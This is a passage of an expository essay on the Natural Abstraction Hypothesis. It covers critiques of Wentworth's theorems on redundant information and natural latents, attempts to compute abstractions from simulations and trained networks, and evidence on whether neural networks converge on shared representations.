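An experiment like the one with the gears and the oil would test the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis directly. For a while, though, Wentworth wrote as if theorems had already settled part of it. He once wrote that it was "now basically proven" that a small summary holds everything about a system that matters far away. Chan, Lang and Jenner disagreed. They think examples and intuition give good evidence for many of the nine claims, but they advised readers not to count the theorems as significant evidence for most of them. Soares came to a similar view after questioning Wentworth. He didn't particularly doubt that the theorems were true, but he thought they supported much less than Wentworth concluded from them.

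### Only finitely many windows

Soares concentrated on a theorem about resampling. Take an endless list of variables, and let F be everything about them that resampling one variable at a time preserves. Then for any function f with finite entropy,

I(f(X); the variables after the k-th | F) → 0 as k grows.

Once F is known, the far end of the list provides almost no further information about f. Soares tried a list that repeated the same variable, and the theorem failed. Wentworth explained that repeats were not allowed, so the theorem needed infinitely many variables. Soares then found an infinite example in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems, and Wentworth agreed that this could happen. But Soares wanted to understand concepts such as "window", which has only finitely many instances.

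The coin from the bag shows how this can go wrong. In a finite run of flips, resampling eventually erases all information about the original flips, so F contains none. The first and last flips still share 0.32 bits given F, however long the run is. In an endless run, redrawing single flips never changes the long-run proportion of heads, so F identifies the coin, and any two flips share no information given F.

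Wentworth had compared his approach to that of physicists, who don't wait for mathematicians to approve every step. Soares replied that physicists use equations that work for finite systems and may break down at infinity, whereas this theorem worked only at infinity.

Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that a gear's speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but that noise has wiped out this information in another galaxy. The Telephone theorem describes only the information that survives in the limit, so it leaves out the gear's speed and nearly every other ordinary concept. Suppose a chain copies one bit with a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step. After 1,000 steps 0.989 bits survive, after a million about 0.013, and in the limit none. The limiting summary is therefore empty, even though the bit is still useful to anyone within the first thousand steps.

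The critics asked whether abstractions come in separate levels or change gradually with distance. They suggested looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which the surviving information hardly falls. For example, if the chain also carries a second bit that has a 10% chance of flipping at each step, the total information drops from two bits to about one within 20 steps, then stays above 0.9 bits until step 10,000.

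Wentworth described a finite result along these lines. The procedure discards n variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss removes the most information about a target Y. The variables cannot contain more than H(Y) bits about Y in total, so at least one step removes H(Y)/n bits or less. At that point, losing any single remaining variable removes at most that much. With a 10-bit target and 1,000 variables, this is at most 0.01 bits, so the remaining information about Y is redundant. But there may be no information left by then. If only one variable recorded Y, the first step removes all of it.

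Wentworth accepted the objection about infinite limits. He said that finite approximations were clearly the right way to go, and that he had kept his proofs as sketches partly because he didn't yet know how to handle the approximations. One critic expected most of the work to be turning the ideas into non-trivial finite statements. Wentworth replied that the finite case had been harder than he expected when he wrote the posts.

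Natural latents, which came at the end of that year, largely answer this objection. In the one-in-a-million chain, the starting bit is a natural latent between the start and step 1,000, with a redundancy error of 0.011 bits. Between the start and step ten million, its redundancy error is a full bit, and the best natural latent is empty. The theory can therefore treat a gear's speed as natural at one distance and not at another. It also works for two windows, not only for infinitely many. But the theorems only describe what follows if the windows have a natural latent with small errors, and somebody still has to find out whether they do.

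### Almost the same predictions

The bounds on natural latents allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the bounds can fail badly when those predictions differ even slightly.

Suppose someone sends a message of a million random bits through a cable. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output will match the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output will be a million unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, because that is the amount of evidence needed to bring one round to the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is empty. Both latents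 have errors of less than a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits.

If the probability is 2⁻ᵐ and the message has 2^(m/2) bits, then as m grows, the errors shrink towards zero while the gap between the latents grows exponentially relative to the divergence, which is m bits. So no theorem can guarantee that agents with a small divergence between their predictions have similar natural latents.

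Several readers doubted that this was a defect. A short paper reporting one decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists describe the brain, so a little evidence should sometimes change a great deal. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would have a separate latent for each of the two hypotheses and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. Alice and Bob would then have both concepts and disagree only about which one applied. This seems a sensible way to think about the cable, but it requires a theory of how agents divide their uncertainty into hypotheses, which natural latents don't provide.

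The post also offers a partial fix. If Alice and Bob build their latents by resampling, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but what they imply about the message and the output differs by only about 100 bits on average. A bound of this kind holds for any two distributions, but it weakens as the number of variables grows, and the post describes it as mediocre.

### Particles or their centre of mass

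All the agenda's definitions start from a list of variables to resample, make independent, or arrange in a chain. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that changing the list can change which abstractions the definitions identify. For example, listing every variable twice makes all information redundant, including the motion of each atom, and merging all the variables into one leaves no information redundant.

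The list can also cause trouble when its length stays the same. Let X1 and X2 be the positions of two equally heavy particles on a line. Suppose that they are jointly normal, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. They share

I(X1; X2) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits.

Someone else might describe the same particles by the sum and difference of their positions, which amounts to using their centre of mass and the distance between them. The covariance of the sum and the difference is

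Var(X1) − Var(X2) = 0,

and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The two new variables therefore share no information at all. Physicists use both descriptions, and converting one into the other takes only simple arithmetic, but only the first contains redundant information.

Wentworth replied that the structure of the universe strongly favours dividing it into small regions of space and time. Influences pass between neighbouring regions, and an animal's senses do not normally deliver information from five distant places already mixed together. People can still describe each region in different ways, but this does not change the shared information. Replacing X1 with its cube, for instance, leaves it at 0.74 bits. When variables are almost copies of their neighbours, he would resample small groups of them together.

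One critic remained sceptical. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, even though it mixes all the particles. It is also hard to allow local mixing while forbidding global mixing. If someone mixes the first particle in a long row with the second, then the second with the third, and so on, the last variable depends on the first particle, even though each step involved only neighbours.

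One possible answer to the centre-of-mass example is that people infer the centre of mass after observing the particles region by region and noticing that they move together. The centre of mass would then be a latent, not one of the observables. This answer works well for rocks and planets, but less well for share prices or the internal variables of a neural network, which have no obvious regions of space to start from.

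A physicist who read the critique had run into the same problem in quantum mechanics. The physicist tries to define the branches of a wavefunction (roughly, the parts of a quantum state that correspond to different outcomes of a measurement) by finding variables that many separate regions of space record redundantly. The work draws on Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism, in which observers can agree about an object because its surroundings contain many copies of the same information about it. This approach also depends on the choice of variables, so several researchers start from regions of space. They require the branches to stay the same however someone redescribes the inside of each region, but not when someone mixes regions together. This requirement is very close to Wentworth's rule and makes the rule seem less ad hoc.

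The physicist also mentioned another way to choose variables, which is to pick ones whose current values predict their future values. The density, velocity and temperature at each point in a fluid come close to meeting this test, because their equations of motion involve hardly any other variables. Most other quantities depend on countless untracked details. One critic understood that Wentworth knew of similar ideas and was deliberately doing something different. But prediction over time might supply something that natural latents lack. According to *The Plan*, natural latents may identify the variables in a high-level law, such as a gas law, but they reveal little about the law itself.

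Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper assumes that the agents can agree on some way to divide what they observe, so it does not settle the dispute over variables. In the two-particle example, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the particles' positions but divide them into different observables. Alice's observables are X1 and X2, and her latent must contain at least 0.74 bits to make them independent. Bob's are the sum and the difference, which are independent without a latent. His latent is therefore empty, and hers is not a function of it.

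### A translation that nobody can carry out

Chan, Lang and Jenner also raised a problem much like that of the encrypted summary. Their example is a one-way permutation, a reshuffling of values that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. One candidate is to raise a fixed number g to the power x and take the remainder after dividing by a prime p:

f(x) = gˣ mod p.

If g is 2 and p is 11, f turns the numbers from 1 to 10 into 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, and anyone could reverse this with a short table. If p is a well-chosen prime with 600 digits, computing f takes a few thousand multiplications, but reversing it with known methods would take ordinary computers far too long to be practical.

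Suppose Alice's concept is X and Bob's is f(X). Since H(X | f(X)) = 0, Alice's concept is exactly a function of Bob's, which is all the translation theorem guarantees. In practice, she would look inside Bob's model and find what seemed to be random digits. She could check a guess about X by applying f to it, but she couldn't read X directly from the digits.

When people say that two minds have the same concept, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy. The theorems cannot express how easy translation is. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of the Universality Hypothesis goes further because it concerns circuits, which are small groups of connected units in a neural network. It therefore covers how networks compute as well as what information they contain.

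Brains and neural networks probably don't encrypt their concepts, but they still need a practical way to represent them. Wentworth gives the example of a chair made of many small patches of wood. If there are 300 patches and each can be in two states, a full table of their joint probabilities has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real mind must use a shorter representation. Wentworth had hoped to show that the exponential family was the natural one, but that argument failed.

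He agreed with the criticism and said that he had mainly been working on representation for the past month. Nearly three years later, *The Plan* still lists "What representations are natural?" as an open question. Another open question is how to fill in realistic details from a summary. For example, someone who knows the temperature of a gas and wants to generate a typical small region of it must first generate a typical boundary for that region, and nobody knows a general way to do this.

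One clue about representation is that nearly all technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. Wentworth would like to know whether this format works for high-level descriptions in general and whether that can be proved. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that people can't keep track of many interactions at once. A computer simulation can calculate that methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, but no textbook has a diagram explaining why, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If the reader is right, the format reflects human limits, and a more capable mind could use representations that people couldn't follow.

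### Small summaries

Wentworth called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", but added that he had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension, meaning how many numbers it needs. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the claim was about the dimension.

The Telephone theorem also applies to a chain that copies a million bits perfectly at every step, and the limiting summary of that chain is all million bits. Wentworth admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited". His intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as necessarily low-dimensional, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

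Natural latents don't fill this gap either. If the cable certainly works, its natural latent is as large as the message. For any exact natural latent,

H(Λ) = I(X1; X2),

so the latent is small only when the observables share little information. How much two halves of a gear share, compared with everything going on inside them, is a fact about gears that no theorem of this kind can supply. The critics thought that experiments might be a better way to establish such facts anyway. For ordinary matter the answer is hardly in doubt, so the missing proof is a weakness in the theory but not much of a reason to reject the claim.

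### How much formality is enough

The critics thought that Wentworth's informal style made such misunderstandings more likely. For instance, when the Telephone theorem's summary is written as f∞, readers can easily imagine a short, meaningful quantity like a temperature, which would be harder if it were written as a table of probabilities for every possible starting state. Nobody had written out full proofs of Wentworth's main theorems until the critics did, about a year and a half after he published them. Soares was concerned about trust, because readers who are told that a result supports a claim assume they can trace the claim back to the mathematics, and he had tried to do this and failed.

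Wentworth answered that one should add formality only when it is the right formality. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, even if this means proving theorems about definitions that don't fit the world. He was trying to find the right definitions quickly. Someone who had asked him about his progress every month or two said they had never felt misled. Wentworth also said that he had talked with Soares when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, and that Soares had helped lower it.

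One of the critics agreed that formalising the wrong idea wastes time, but thought more precision would produce useful results sooner. Later events mostly support this. The conjecture about stochastic latents was precise enough for outsiders to find the error in its first proof and for a computer to check the second. But the critics learned only from private conversation that the proof about maximum entropy had failed. Wentworth has a point about timing, though, because anyone who spent 2022 perfecting the resampling theory would have seen natural latents replace much of it a year later.

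### Speed and temperature, or mixtures of them

In 2023 the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once, with no way to divide it into separate concepts. For the gear, this information might be the pair (ω, T), its speed and temperature. But the pair

(ω·T, ω/T)

contains the same information, because multiplying its two entries gives ω² and dividing the first by the second gives T². The translation theorem identifies a latent only up to relabelling, so it has no reason to prefer one pair to the other. It therefore gives no support to claim 1b, that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set.

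Condensation makes some progress here because it separates speed from temperature when they affect different observables. Each set of observables has only one concept, so the concepts form a discrete list. By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, two agents with perfect condensations share this list. This is the closest any theorem comes to claim 1b. However, the theorem requires the agents to start from the same observables, and condensation cannot separate two quantities that affect exactly the same ones.

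None of the theorems rules out Soares's view, which is that the real world will be much less tidy. He thinks that once the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and goals will determine which ones it pays attention to.

### Whether learners find them

The translation theorem assumes that the agents already make the right predictions. Showing that most minds would end up with natural abstractions would require what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a proof that systems under a certain kind of pressure, such as natural selection or training, develop a certain property. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no such theorem for any form of the Universality Hypothesis. The 2025 paper suggests that limited memory and unreliable inputs favour natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer this only as an intuition.

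A reviewer of the critique said the agenda should engage more with learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. A problem can require few examples but still take gradient descent a very large number of steps. Suppose each example consists of 100 random bits and a label, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in 50 hidden positions is odd or even. A little over 100 examples are usually enough to find the positions by solving a set of linear equations. Gradient descent does very badly because a learner that has found 49 of the 50 positions still predicts the label no better than chance, so training has no partial successes to build on. The number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden positions.

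A hidden parity can be an exact natural latent. Let X1 and X2 be two strings of 100 bits that are random except that the parity of 50 hidden positions in X1 always equals the parity of 50 hidden positions in X2. Either string determines the parity, and the strings are independent once the parity is known. By the translation theorem, if an agent predicts the strings correctly and has a latent that mediates between them, that latent must contain the parity. But a neural network trained on the strings would probably never learn to predict them correctly, so the theorem would not apply to it. Temperature is far easier to learn than a hidden parity, and most everyday concepts are presumably more like temperature, but the present theory does not distinguish between the two.

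In *The Plan*, Wentworth says that understanding how networks learn will probably require something like singular learning theory, which connects what a model learns with the geometry of its errors across all possible parameter settings. A reader objected that the theory's basic version describes a learner that can compare every setting, whereas real training takes small steps from a starting point. Such training can find a solution with a thousand parts only if the solution can be built from smaller pieces that each help a little.

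Outside the agenda, there is at least one proof that learners converge. Ziyin and Chuang explain a result about a kind of deep linear network, a simplified neural network without the non-linear steps that let ordinary ones compute complicated functions. When two such networks with different widths and depths are trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network using small random batches of examples, every layer of one ends up with the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation.

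Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not have this property, so it must come from the training process. That fits Wentworth's view that selection, and not just good performance, leads minds to the same concepts. But networks used in practice are not linear, and the proof suggests at least six ways the match can fail. "Up to a rotation" is also a significant qualification, because a rotation and a change of scale turned two correlated positions into a sum and difference that are independent.

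The table below sets each of the nine claims against the theorem that comes closest to supporting it.

| Claim | Closest theorem | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The universe abstracts well | None | Little, since hardly anyone disputes it |
| 1a. Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions | The translation theorem, and the convergence proof for deep linear networks | A proof that realistic learners reach natural latents |
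| 1b. These abstractions form a roughly discrete set | Eisenstat's agreement theorem | A reason to expect shared observables and good condensations |
| 1c. Most general-purpose systems can learn all of them | None | An account of which natural latents are learnable |
| 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both use them | None | Evidence from experiments |
| 2a. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | The translation theorem, which shows that a mediating latent must be redundant to guarantee translation | Evidence that the concepts people use meet this condition |
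| 2b. Mathematics can make "redundant information" precise | The theorems on natural latents, including the computer-checked result | A rule for choosing the observables, and an account of computation |
| 2c. Most information in our universe is not redundant | None | Measurements of how much distant parts of real systems share |
| 2d. Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this | The Telephone theorem, which shows that information cannot increase along a chain | A proof that real systems lose most of their information, and how quickly |

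## Attempts to extract natural abstractions from data

Filling several of the gaps in that table requires measurements, and Wentworth set out to make some in April 2021 with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. He planned one kind of experiment for each of his three claims. He would test whether the world abstracts well by simulating a realistic system in detail and checking whether the information that matters far away fits into a small summary. He would test whether people use the same abstractions by checking whether they recognise the summary, as they would if the summary of a simulated gearbox were the rotation of its gears. He would test convergence by training several kinds of network in an environment with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside the networks.

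The first two experiments need an algorithm that finds the abstractions in a simulation. The third also needs a way to check whether a network has learned a given abstraction. Wentworth expected to alternate between experiments and theorems until he could use the finished "abstraction thermometer" on the real world. A reviewer of the announcement complained that it didn't explain what would count as success or failure. That seems fair, since the final test was whether people would recognise the output, and he didn't say how much of it they had to recognise.

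### Why direct calculation is too slow

To calculate what a toaster's state reveals about a distant thermometer, a computer has to add up the probabilities of everything the air in between might be doing. If the air consisted of 100 variables with two states each, a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years. Some systems, such as simple chains, allow shortcuts. But Wentworth pointed out in his September 2021 progress report that the general problem is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions. Counting the solutions to a problem is at least as hard as working out whether one exists.

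Wentworth hoped that the Telephone theorem would make most of this work unnecessary. An algorithm could ignore the air and solve equations for a quantity that comes out the same in both regions, which would also be a compact way to store the abstraction. He thought he was "very close" to a program that could take in a simulation and return its natural abstractions. But the form he proposed for those abstractions relied on the exponential-family argument that later failed, and he reported in his end-of-2022 update that he still had no efficient algorithm.

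### A linear world

The calculation is easy if every variable is a weighted sum of others plus normally distributed noise. *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) describes an experiment on a random network of this kind, with 50,000 variables spread over a plane and connected to their neighbours. The network is a rough model of a solid object whose parts push on one another while heat makes them move randomly.

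The experiment compared two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables. In a linear system, everything that can be learned about one neighbourhood from the other is contained in a table of the covariances between them. The number of independent patterns in this table equals the number of variables needed for a complete summary. The table had at most seven such patterns and probably about three, because the weaker ones looked like rounding errors. A third neighbourhood gave a similar result, and its two most important summary variables were almost the same as before (correlations of about 0.996).

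As the neighbourhood grew, its edge grew too, but the summary stayed the same size. This suggests that the summary was not just the variables on the edge, which trivially form a complete summary because any influence has to pass through them. Connecting variables at random, regardless of distance, produced larger summaries of 10 to 12 variables that matched less reliably.

This is good evidence that small, stable summaries exist in one artificial world. It can't show that these summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

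Wentworth planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as linear, but this approximation misses how chaotic systems lose information. For example, if a rule doubles a number at every step on an endless line, 0.6 becomes 1.2, and anyone who sees 1.2 can work backwards. On a circle of length 1, whole turns drop out, so 0.6 and 0.1 both become 0.2, and nobody can tell which was the starting number. The two systems look identical close up because both double small distances, so a local approximation leaves out the wrapping that loses the information. Wentworth gave up on the linear approach and went back to theory.

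Wentworth (2023) later returned to simple physical systems in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, which considers two separate clusters of particles and the gravitational potential that one produces at each particle in the other. Physics gives a strong reason to expect that a few numbers can summarise this interaction. If the clusters are ten times as far apart as they are wide, the total mass and centre of mass of one cluster usually determine its potential at the other to within about 1%.

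### Handwritten digits and the Game of Life

In 2022 Wentworth reported two other experiments, neither of which he had written up in full. In one, he and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. He said the attempt "basically did not work", although the game seems an ideal test because people already recognise larger patterns in it, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid.

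The other experiment used a small network, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, that turns a short list of numbers into an image of a digit. Wentworth calculated how each pixel would respond to a tiny change in each number. He found that separate chunks of the image depended strongly on the same few combinations of numbers and were otherwise nearly independent, as a local version of the hypothesis predicts. He also found inputs that made two separately trained networks produce nearly the same image. The ways in which that image could change were roughly the same in both networks.

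Wentworth called this rough heuristic testing. A reader doubted that such methods could reveal much about how networks work, because two networks can behave alike on realistic images and still differ greatly in their internal structure. The objection is strong for the second result, because both networks had learned to imitate the same images and so should agree about how those images vary, whatever concepts they use.

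An earlier experiment on a network that classifies the digits had gone worse. Wentworth calculated which small changes to the training images would shift the network's parameters in the directions that affect its errors most. A handful of images that the network got wrong, or barely got right, dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for had little influence on them.

### Calculating a latent by resampling

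Natural latents gave the project a more precise target. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) presents a way to construct one without guessing it first. Suppose there are three batches of 500 rolls of the same biased die. To replace the first batch, draw a plausible bias based on the other two and generate 500 new rolls from it. Do the same for the second and third batches, always using the original rolls from the other two. The 1,500 new rolls are the latent, X′, which retains the bias the batches had in common but not the details of the original rolls.

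With three or more observables, if any stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, the errors of X′ are guaranteed to be larger by at most factors of 9 and 7 for the two kinds of error. Large errors in X′ therefore rule out a stochastic natural latent with very small errors.

The post tests this on 24 noisy measurements of one normally distributed quantity, with noise half as large as the quantity's spread. The quantity is a known latent to compare with X′.

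| Error | Known latent | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Redundancy, using one measurement | 2.139 bits | 2.131 bits |
| Redundancy, using all but one | 0.030 bits | 0.030 bits |

X′ does almost exactly as well as the known latent. Both have a large error in the second row because the other 23 measurements add a lot of information about the latent beyond what one measurement provides. Grouping the measurements into three batches of eight would reduce the known latent's error to 0.78 bits. The guarantee is much less precise than the match in the table suggests. It rules out a latent whose errors are both below 0.13 bits, but not one with errors of, say, 0.2 bits.

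The method also has practical drawbacks. It requires the probability of each observable given all the others, which is easy to calculate for a normal distribution but very hard for photographs. Its output is a set of invented data that contains the shared information only implicitly, so someone still has to extract the bias from the 1,500 rolls.

When a reader asked how to find natural latents in Llama, Meta's language model, the answer was instead to find a promising internal signal by any available method, then check whether it satisfies the conditions for a natural latent under some choice of observables. Resampling would mainly help to rule out better latents, for instance when designing a toy environment. How to do the check in a large network was still a "big open question".

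### Looking for triples

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposes searching a dataset for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. This search doesn't require constructing a latent. In the garden with equal cells, suppose Alice also finds a tuft of fur that reveals only whether the visitor was a dog or a cat. Once she knows any one of the sound, the print and the fur, learning a second doesn't help her predict the third. The three variables therefore meet the condition, and the next step is to compute what all three determine, which is the species.

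Three unrelated variables would also pass, so the search must also check that the variables share information. The search could be long, since 1,000 variables form about 166 million triples. The post proposed the search in August 2025 but reported no results. The computer-checked proof of 2026 justifies the next step but gives no efficient way to carry it out.

### An image editor

Starting in late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into a product, an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image generator and let users change them. If the latents matched human concepts, a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. Users' reactions would then show how well the theory worked.

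They called the project a "speedrun" because they tried the easiest option at each step. It didn't work very well. Wentworth judged the results about as good as those with the digit network, where he had been satisfied if anything in the image moved in a natural way. They learned little from the failure because the fault could lie in the theory, the choice of observables or one of the shortcuts, and they later considered the speedrun a major mistake.

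They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluids. Engineers who simulate fluids at several scales have to choose the summary quantities for each scale by hand, and a program that found them automatically could be far more efficient. By the end of 2024 this project had produced nothing notable either. Two years earlier, Wentworth had written that theory was advancing faster than he expected and practice more slowly, which he called a possible sign that theory was losing touch with reality. He wasn't too worried then because the difference was small, but the later projects give more reason for concern.

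### What the critics wanted to see

Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023 that there were few published experiments on a hypothesis that Wentworth himself called empirical. They accepted that some tests had to wait for better theory but thought others could start immediately, and that even planning them would help the theorists. They sketched one that uses the handwritten digits:

1. Train a model that estimates the probability of any image of 784 pixels.
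2. Start with a latent that copies the whole image, so that it trivially makes the pixels independent.
3. Train the latent to keep as little information as possible while the pixels stay nearly independent given its value.
4. Separately, resample the image one pixel at a time for many rounds and see what survives.

If the theory is right, both procedures should keep roughly the same information, ideally which digit it is and the handwriting style. A further check would use images of only one digit, in which case the latent should keep only the style. Success would support the claims that abstractions are discrete, that people and networks share them, and that redundancy defines them.

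The critics offered this as a starting point and listed several problems. The model might assign high probabilities to images that look nothing like digits. The latent might store the right information in a form nobody could read, which would be hard to tell apart from a failure. Resampling a finite system for long enough also usually erases everything, so the experimenters would have to decide in advance when to stop.

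Wentworth's general answer is that theory should come first. In *The Plan*, he and Lorell argue that engineering by trial and error works well mainly where a solid theory has already narrowed the options. Wentworth has also written that researchers can't say anything useful about a network's representations until they know what kinds of pattern in the world it represents. For example, many interpretability researchers look for "sparse features", which are patterns of activity that are usually off. He thinks these correspond to something common in the world but are probably far from a complete list. On this view, a test run before the theory is worked out is likely to measure the wrong thing.

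That is a reasonable argument against reading too much into a failed test, but a weaker one for running few tests. The critics' experiment would have tested the definitions used at the time, and a clear failure could have exposed the faults in those definitions sooner.

### Recovering the laws of physics

There are still few tests of natural latents on real data or trained networks. The nearest published result from 2025 or 2026 is probably the scoring of language-model features for condensation, a separate theory. A companion to the February 2026 essay on coarse-graining surveys a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to recover physical laws. It concludes that accurate prediction isn't enough, and that the successful systems had a good deal of physics built in.

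In 2022 Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data about the Sun, planets and major moons, then searched for a formula that matched what it had learned. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation without supplying any masses, but they had built in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained general-purpose networks on simulated orbits. The networks predicted the next positions very accurately, but the force law extracted from their predictions was physically meaningless.

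This is a warning for anyone who hopes to read the structure of the world out of a trained network, but it doesn't necessarily count against natural latents. A planet's past and future positions both depend on a few lasting facts, such as the size, shape and orientation of its orbit. A network could represent all of these and predict well without representing the force that produces the orbit. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that natural latents reveal little about laws.

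AI-Newton, which Fang and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to the abstraction thermometer. It received data from 46 simulated mechanics experiments, including positions, times and the experimental settings, but no concept of mass, energy or force. It proposed its own concepts and kept those that led to simpler and more general laws. It rediscovered the conservation of energy and Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, with variables that corresponded to the familiar quantities. Its designers still had to decide what counts as a plausible concept and how concepts combine, and it has not been tested in a field whose concepts nobody knows.

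### Starting from the world or from the network

By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had divided the remaining work into two parts. The "territory-first" part is the search for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries of them suitable. It includes the gas argument, the Telephone theorem and natural latents.

The "mind-first" part starts from networks trained on images or video of the physical world. Researchers would examine what each network represents and how, repeat this with other designs and datasets, and look for what stays the same. The aim is to learn how networks encode structure during training, without knowing beforehand what that structure is. Researchers could then work backwards from a trained network to the abstractions in its environment. Each part would help the other, since a pattern found in many networks would be a clue about the world, and a theory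 of physical summaries could help researchers decide what to look for in networks.

Wentworth prefers to look for natural abstractions in images rather than text because words are already human abstractions. A network trained on text may show how the words "human" and "dog" relate, but connecting this to actual humans and dogs takes further work. An interpretability researcher replied that the structure of the world also shapes text, so the main lessons should carry over. Another found images messier, because a photograph is a grid of coloured dots from one camera angle, while text already contains the word "chair". Wentworth answered that getting from dots to chairs is one of the main things to explain. His argument is stronger if the goal is to discover where abstractions come from, because text already contains many of them.

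A reader of *The Plan* thought both parts were too ambitious. The reader argued that Wentworth and Lorell jump from a few examples to a general theory, as Francis Bacon accused the followers of Aristotle of doing. In the reader's view, the theory therefore treats a particular tree and the general concept of a tree as the same sort of thing. The reader recommended studying individual words in detail and generalising slowly.

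Wentworth and Lorell describe the mind-first part as wide open and have no central result for it yet. But comparing what different networks represent doesn't require one, and researchers outside the agenda have been doing it for years.

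## Whether trained neural networks converge on shared concepts

Until 2023 the results of such comparisons were mixed. Chris Olah and colleagues found units that detect edges and curves in several image classifiers with different designs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) surveys much of the other favourable evidence. In 2015, for example, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, with a simple adjustable layer in between. If the hybrid works, the two networks must represent pictures in compatible ways at the join. It worked even when one network had been trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places, although early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same pattern across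 a range of vision networks.

However, many units respond to an odd mixture of things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the mixtures seem to be peculiar to each network. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the 2023 critique, also studied small networks with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda. These networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example by working out the result of shuffling five cards one way and then another. All the networks used the same general method, which relies on writing the shuffles as matrices. But there are several ways to do this, and which ones a network learned depended on its random starting values. This fits the claim that systems learn subsets of the same abstractions, but it also means that two networks with the same task and design can learn different subsets.

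### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The present debate began when Huh and colleagues generalised from the favourable evidence and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the pictures and text used to train the networks.

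A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network places close together. For a vision network and a language network, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision network, and for its caption the ten nearest captions according to the language network. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all n pictures:

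score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, with k = 10.

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for picture i. Identical representations score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks using photographs of places and found that networks that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weak networks did. They also compared vision networks with language networks. The better a language network was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. However, the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether this was strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with much still to explain.

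They suggested three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved convergence in an idealised world, where every sensor records each event without losing any information. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, its representation f satisfies

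f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant.

The fraction is how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If umbrellas and puddles each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the fraction is 50. It is the same whether a network is trained on photographs or on perfect descriptions of them, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. The team found something like this with colours, where representations learned from text and from the colours that occur together in photographs both had roughly the layout of human colour perception.

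Real sensors lose information. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech, and no caption conveys everything about a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues therefore expected shared information to limit how well networks trained on two kinds of data can agree. The theory of natural latents suggests a similar limit. If X1 is a photograph and X2 is its caption, a natural latent contains only what someone could recover from either one alone, and the theory gives no reason to expect agreement about the rest.

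### Scores that chance can produce

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how high such scores would be if two networks had nothing in common. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures and recalculated the scores, since any similarity that remained would be an artefact.

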